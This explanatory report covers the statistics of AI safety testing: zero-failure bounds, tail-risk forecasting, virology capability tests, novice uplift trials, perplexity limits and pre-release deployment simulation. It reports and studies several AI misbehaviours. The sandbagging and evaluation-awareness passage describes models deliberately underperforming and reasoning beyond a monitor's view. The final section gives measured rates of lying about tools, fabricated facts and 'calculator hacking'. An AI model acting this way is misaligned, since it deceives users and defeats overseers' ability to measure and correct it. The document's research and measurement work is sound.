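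How strong a clean result is as evidence, compared with a single failure, depends on how common failures are. If the acceptable failure rate is half the risky one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the risky rate is about ln 2 / n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that is 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence. Kaur calculates that at a risky rate of 1%, it provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

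In 520 prompts, a system that fails 1% of the time would average 5.2 failures, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would average 2.6. A single failure is fewer than either average, so it is evidence for the lower rate, under which it is 6.8 times as likely. A result with no failures is 13.7 times as likely under the lower rate. If the lower rate is half the higher one, as it is here, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

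This calculation concerns only how often the system fails. One confirmed failure is still an existence proof that it can produce the harmful answer.

### Attacks that work equally well on safe systems

The same reasoning applies when a skilled tester adapts to the system's answers. Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the probabilities that the whole procedure gets a harmful answer from an unsafe system (q₁) and from a safe one (q₀). If it gets none, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

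Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. A single unsuccessful campaign has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, so it shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. Now suppose q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85. One unsuccessful campaign then shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five in a row shift them by a factor of 7.6, which is still less than one campaign in the first case.

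If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A success wouldn't change them either, because it is equally likely against a safe system. The procedure has a high success rate against unsafe systems in all three cases, so we can't tell from that rate alone whether its results are informative.

To estimate q₁, testers need a model they already know is unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but rarely report how often the procedure succeeds against them. The real target may also behave differently if it detects the test (evaluation awareness). An unsuccessful campaign would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies. Estimating q₀ is harder because someone has to decide which model counts as safe.

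Campaigns also have to be independent to count as separate trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information.

### Prompts that resemble one another

Benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates, so a system that refuses one will probably refuse its near-copies. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with

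effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 274 independent prompts, and the bound after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to 1.1%. This is only an approximation for rare failures. Letting failure rates vary between groups according to a beta distribution gives about 0.8%. A further difficulty is that a clean test can't reveal ρ, because it has no failures that could cluster. Testers have to take the value from other tests.

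Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts with similar meanings within each of four sets of attacks. They found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. With a factor of 5.6, 520 prompts would count as 93 independent samples, and the bound would be 3.2%. Their method counts each group as one sample, which may be too strict when prompts in the group differ in ways that affect the model's response.

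Several answers to one prompt are not independent trials of the system. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt from this, but not per answer, which is what users receive. One of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its answers.

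### Test prompts and real use

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompt that testers used. Suppose testers use only English prompts, but 1% of the system's uses are in another language, and the system fails on 5% of those. In 300 million uses it would fail 150,000 times in that language, and testing more English prompts would not reveal these failures.

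Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means the same wording or meaning, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. But most of those queries were ordinary questions, while the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

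Stopping rules can also undermine the bound. A developer might respond to each failure with a fix and then test new prompts until 300 in a row pass. Even if the fixes do nothing and the failure rate stays at 1%, a run of 300 passes will occur after about 1,900 prompts on average, so the developer can't apply the rule of three to the final 300 as if they were the whole test.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on the chance that the next use will show a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. The bound stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop testing. The idea comes from estimating how many animals belong to undiscovered species. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the classic Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session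 will show a new kind is 12 in 10,000. Li and colleagues extend their bound to test prompts that differ from real use, but the developer has to know how they differ. The bound doesn't cover kinds of failure already seen, which the developer must fix or count separately.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Even when a test produces no failures, testers can estimate each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, and some prompts will have a much higher chance than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt will be in a much larger number of uses.

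They convert each prompt's chance of producing the harmful answer, P, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln P)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the tail should be close to a line under fairly general conditions.

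For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5, and a straight line means it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

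Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

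Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to 300 million uses would cover more than five orders of magnitude, and the developer wouldn't control what users request.

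### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed why such forecasts go wrong. Some of the error is noise from having few prompts, and some comes from the tail curving away from the line. A more dangerous error occurs when real use includes a rare kind of risky prompt that the test happened to miss. The line then describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

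They also tried the method on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, were too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast fell furthest short, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, whereas Jones and colleagues used at least 100, so the error may be smaller in a test with more prompts. With 5,000 test prompts, forecasts for four of five other measures, including the length and toxicity of replies, were too high on average.

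Schwarzer and Niekum try to make the forecasts more accurate by training the model until its tail fits the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts also improved the forecasts, but the models they checked had stopped giving usable replies to ordinary questions and mostly produced asterisks. Gentler training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and left the models working normally.

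### Estimating very small probabilities directly

Forecasts need a probability for each prompt, and sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, then sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's failure rate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of this size from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

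With these estimates, they found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. One request about spreading xenophobia had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B, while the most effective of 25 rewordings had a 28% chance. They also accurately forecast the worst case among unseen prompts. But they had split the rewordings at random, so the test and deployment sets would have contained versions of the same requests, which made the task much easier than forecasting a new kind of request.

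People without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first find prompts that produce somewhat bad behaviour, then search near those for worse, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Five steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of 1 in 100,000. They used this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. They generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure that strings together fragments of text, and they warn that the results are not estimates of how often such answers occur in real use.

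In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used small models to compare several methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for a triggering prompt often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which, like a test with no failures, does not show that the risk is zero. A method that works on the model's internal activity avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. They suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophe may reasonably prefer this method, while someone for whom false alarms are a serious problem should choose a less biased one.

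## Capability tests and trials of human uplift

Researchers use capability tests and uplift trials to study whether a model's harmful answers would help anyone cause harm, because the frequency of those answers doesn't measure this. A capability test, or probe, measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Biology allows the clearest comparison, because researchers have tested models alone, novices using models at a computer, and novices using models in a laboratory.

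### From a score to a harm

A capability score measures a hazard. Before the hazard leads to an injury, someone has to want to do harm, get the model's help despite any safeguards, use it correctly and finish the task. Suppose half of the people who try to misuse a model get its help, 40% of those use it correctly, and 5% of those finish. Then 1% of those who try succeed. If a new model scores much higher on a test but its users still lack the manual skill to finish, that 1% may hardly change.

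Some of these people would have succeeded without the model, so there are two ways to express uplift:

relative uplift = chance of success with the model / chance without it

absolute uplift = chance of success with the model − chance without it

Relative uplift leaves out the baseline, like the ratio for smokers in the first section. The number of additional successes equals the number of attempts times the absolute uplift.

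A low capability score used to be more informative about safety than a high one. A researcher on the laboratory trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that companies could until recently help rule out risks by showing that models did worse than experts on biology tests. A model that can't answer experts' questions is unlikely to make a novice into an expert. When models began to beat the experts in early 2025, the tests could no longer help rule out the risk, but they didn't establish it either, because a model that can answer such questions won't necessarily give a novice an expert's abilities.

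### Why a low score can mislead

A low score is reassuring only if testers drew out the model's full ability. They can fail to do so, which is called under-elicitation, by wording a question badly, allowing too little time, or withholding tools that a real user would have.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them to choose the next step. They graded each choice on 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory had actually decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Yet hints of a single sentence showed that the agents had the knowledge they had failed to apply. The 40% therefore describes how the agents perform without guidance, and a user who knew what to ask could get more from them. (With 20 tasks and one run per task,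 the score is also imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48%.)

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so if it recognizes a test and expects a high score to lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. Sandbagging is a negative systematic error in the measurement equation from the first section, so asking more questions doesn't remove it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts that models' awareness of being evaluated will increase further as they improve, which would give them more opportunity to sandbag.

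Crude sandbagging is easy to detect. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that guessed would get about 50 right, and rarely fewer than 38. A model that knew most of the answers and avoided them all would score close to zero. But if it aimed for 50 correct answers, its score would look the same as a guessing model's.

One way to detect deliberate underperformance is to train the model briefly on a few correct answers and then test it on different questions. A few dozen examples can't teach a model virology, so a large improvement would suggest that it already had the knowledge. The same check can reveal under-elicitation, since it doesn't depend on why the first score was low. However, it requires permission to train the model, and a model that doesn't improve may still be underperforming deliberately.

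### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions SecureBio gave them, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model, had beaten 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

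The experts' low average reflects the difficulty of the questions. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Someone who guessed at each statement would get a 4-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a 10-statement question right 1 time in 1,024. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask a colleague or an AI model.

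Virologists who answer 22% of these questions correctly still carry out successful experiments. The score doesn't measure the chance of completing an experiment, so a score of 60% doesn't make a model nearly three times as likely as those virologists to help someone complete one. The result does show that models have troubleshooting knowledge that was once rare even among specialists.

### Novices at a computer

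A novice may not know how to get at that knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer) with people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between access to AI models and access to only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically each completed one longer task under one of the two conditions. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex ones.

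Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four benchmarks had scores from experts who had only the internet, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary written with AI assistance, gives the underlying accuracies as 5% without models and 17% with them. This is an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points, and novices with models still got most questions wrong. The ratio of the two accuracies is only 3.4, so 4.16 is probably an adjusted estimate from a statistical model.

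Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts. The latest models score about twice as high alone as those novices did, but they are newer than most of the models in the trial. A novice who can't judge an answer may ask the wrong question, reject good advice, or choose the wrong model when two disagree. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants were not getting the best results they could from the models.

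The trial also provides some evidence about whether people can get help from the models despite their safeguards. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. But they were being paid to take part and were answering test questions, and someone planning an attack might make requests that the safeguards detect more reliably.

The estimate of 4.16 could be too high or too low. Only ten people answered the written questions, and answers from one person resemble one another, much as the prompts in a benchmark do. Some participants also had experience in testing AI models, which most novices lack. Zhang's group gave everyone doing one long task the scientific paper it was based on. This helped the comparison group and so probably reduced the measured uplift.

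### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices do physical laboratory work. At Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

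The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so one or two lucky participants could change the result.

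The trial was still large enough to rule out a big effect in this setting. By a standard formula for comparing two proportions, the 95% interval for absolute uplift runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a 15-point gain that is well outside the interval. According to METR's essay, the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

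Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but other versions of the model gave broadly similar estimates.

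The AI group also got further through the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and those in the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong's team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step except the last one in a task that involved assembling DNA. This progress is an intermediate effect. Some of the participants who were further along after eight weeks might have finished with more time, but we can't tell from the trial how many.

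### Why the results differ

The three results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. The Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model can write, the computer trial measures what a novice can write with a model's help, and the laboratory trial measures what a novice can make with that help. Some of the model's knowledge is lost when novices use it to write answers, and more is lost when they use it in the laboratory.

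The difficulty of manual work explains why few people finished in either group, but it doesn't by itself explain why the groups finished at similar rates. Suppose success requires both correct information and manual skill, and 10% of people have the skill. If a model raises the share with correct information from 20% to 80%, success still rises fourfold, from 2% to 8%. Unless the similar rates were due to chance, the gain in correct information must have been smaller in the laboratory.

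One reason is that the internet alone was often enough. Over half of the internet group grew cells successfully, so a perfect assistant could have made success on that task at most 1.8 times as likely. The questions in the computer trial were much harder for people without AI, which left room for a fourfold gain. Some laboratory knowledge is also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

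The novices also had trouble using the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in growing cells. According to Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice could spend days acting on an error that an experienced biologist might catch.

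### Wrong advice in the laboratory trial

Predictions about newer models depend heavily on how much of the failure came from bad advice and how much from a lack of manual skill. Better models can correct bad advice but may not help as much with manual skill.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organization, read the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They concentrated on how participants chose the materials and method for the DNA task, a step that requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the manual work.

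However, many of them had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 used the right materials, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate among people who could have succeeded was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

If all 60 participants had made the right choices and succeeded as often as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. But it suggests that wrong choices at a computer prevented about as many successes as the participants achieved.

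Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice, including on this choice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes, and they handle poorly worded questions better, which novices are likely to ask. The null result therefore does not describe current systems, and measuring how much they help would require a new trial. It remains a useful baseline for how novices perform without AI.

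Newer benchmarks may help predict human uplift because they more closely reflect laboratory conditions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built on images and charts chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that people encounter in practice. A novice's photograph of a failed experiment is more like the raw data than the published images.

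### Novices and experts

One objection to both trials is that they studied novices rather than experts. Most novices failed because they lacked manual skill, which trained biologists already have. Trained biologists can also recognize bad advice. A small improvement in experts' ability could therefore matter more than a large one in novices'.

Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts each attempt an attack. AI raises each novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and each expert's from 1% to 1.5%. The expected number of successful attacks then rises by 0.02 among the novices and 0.05 among the experts, although the relative uplift is much larger for the novices. An expert's attack might also be more severe.

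If there were 10,000 novices instead of 1,000, they would account for 0.2 additional attacks, four times as many as the experts. This potential difference in numbers is the main argument for studying novices. Zhang and colleagues stress that AI enlarges the pool of people with enough knowledge to attempt serious misuse, and very few people are experts. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would attempt an attack, which neither trial measured.

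Testing experts is also harder. METR's essay gives the example of AI helping a team of experts design a new weapon. Researchers would have to recruit teams of specialists and decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved, and the work could be dangerous. The essay recommends piloting such trials now. Until they exist, a finding that AI gives novices little uplift shouldn't be taken to mean that it gives experts little uplift.

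### Problems in running uplift trials

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials in fields including biology, cybersecurity and education. They identified nine methodological problems, most of which also affected the two biology trials.

Three of the problems with human uplift trials arise before a trial begins. Researchers can study only a few of the routes to a harm, and finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. They have to choose which tools the comparison group may use, which is difficult now that search engines include AI. And they can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and less at stake.

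Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and they improve with practice. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to show little uplift at first, but thought the beginner might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use the tools. Everyone in the laboratory trial received four hours of training in using AI. This probably made the groups more alike, but it may not have been enough to show what a practised user could do.

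The AI system can also change during a trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week laboratory trial, and the AI group was allowed to use it, so the result is an average over several models. Sometimes researchers don't know about a change. One interviewee found that a supposedly unchanged model had started refusing more requests.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI is harder than keeping patients away from an experimental drug. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group later reported occasional AI use, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. As the trial went on, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

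Trial results can also be hard to interpret because companies often publish too little about how long participants had or what they were asked to do, sometimes for security reasons. Results also go out of date as models and users improve. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem if researchers keep updating the comparison group's tools. If each of six generations of models makes success 1.2 times as likely as the one before, each trial will show only a small uplift, but the chance of success will have roughly tripled.

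Uplift trials are also slow and expensive. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR's essay therefore proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still reliable, and using benchmarks for models released in between.

This is the trial-level approach to surrogate endpoints described earlier. Each new trial would show how much uplift had changed since the previous one, and researchers could compare that with the change in benchmark scores. But at two trials a year, collecting ten of these comparisons would take about five years, and a relationship found among the early models might not hold for the later ones. Testing several models in each trial would speed this up, and METR's essay notes that adding a model is fairly cheap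 once researchers have recruited the participants.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Benchmarks also lose their value when models get nearly everything right. Pachocki therefore proposes tracking something more basic, which is how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and its standard measure is the loss, or log-perplexity:

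loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of a test text, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for n tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%, and a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This is part of the case for measuring perplexity, since benchmarks can only be written for abilities that someone has already thought of.

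Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specified milestone. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

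A limit on loss would account for more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But perplexity is further from harm than a capability test, because it measures what a model has learned before anyone trains it to do particular tasks. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, that developers use different test data, and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. It also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable.

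Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's loss figures and welcomes shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main drawback is that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, can greatly increase what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss.

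Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

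A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Across these four models, R² between loss and the index is about 0.01. The sample is small and selective, and R² would probably be much higher across all models since GPT-3.5. But that higher figure would have the pooling problem described earlier, because a limit would have to distinguish between models that are close together.

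Kaplan also warns that developers could game a limit on loss, and that the limit might lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals if the rewards are flawed. A limit could therefore reduce the proxy while increasing the danger, like the medical treatments with side effects. In Anthropic's recent automated tests, models with larger-scale pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, which might be another reason not to restrict pretraining alone. But Kaplan cautions that greater evaluation awareness makes those results harder to interpret.

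Kaplan favours a combination of measures over a single threshold on loss. Developers would run capability benchmarks on finished models, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. They would also let outside auditors work inside the company and wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor.

Both sides, including Kaplan, agree that pretraining is worth watching closely because a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it out where a monitor could read it. Two finished models with the same benchmark score may therefore differ in how easy they are to monitor, and pretraining loss could help show which one needs closer attention.

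## Predicting failure rates in deployment before release

Capability and uplift measures don't show how often a model will misbehave once millions of people are using it. Developers use tests to estimate this rate before release, and afterwards they can measure it in real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the estimates with the measured rates for a series of OpenAI models. They also tested a new forecasting method called deployment simulation.

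### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have an AI grader label every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that get a label is the forecast. The researchers then freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
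5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the grader finds hate speech in 25 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. The prompts are a sample of ordinary use, so this figure applies to ordinary use, unlike an attack success rate. It estimates the a × p part of the expected-harm product in one step.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve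 its models. The rates may therefore be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole, particularly if people choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulator and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

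### The direction of change

The simplest prediction is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses when deciding whether to launch a model. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They cover nine categories, which gives 27 cases over three releases.

In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell, as the simulation predicted, from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

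The simulation's advantage is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. The simulation was right in all five, but three of them concerned extremism. None of the models had failed on any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction.

The 13 cases are those where the real change turned out to be large. In the other 14, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Developers don't know the real change before release, so they have to start from the forecast. Based on the published rates, which are rounded, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. Of those 12, the direction was right in 10, and the real change was at least that large in 7.

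### The size of the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is high mainly because some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates correlate with the real rates almost as well (0.87) as the forecasts do (0.88). According to the theory of surrogate endpoints, a better test is to compare changes in the rates. For the 27 cases above, the R² between the simulated and real changes is about 0.36 on the same scale, without correcting for noise.

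The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
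| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the old rate, but the results did not support it. The team scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. The simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, where the old rate was already close.

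The simulation scored better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't count this as a confirmed prediction because it corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the results. One correction made the difficult prompts look better. Another fixed a typo in the old rate for fabricated facts (74 instead of 267.7) that had made the simulation look better.

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far developers can rely on the method in its current form.

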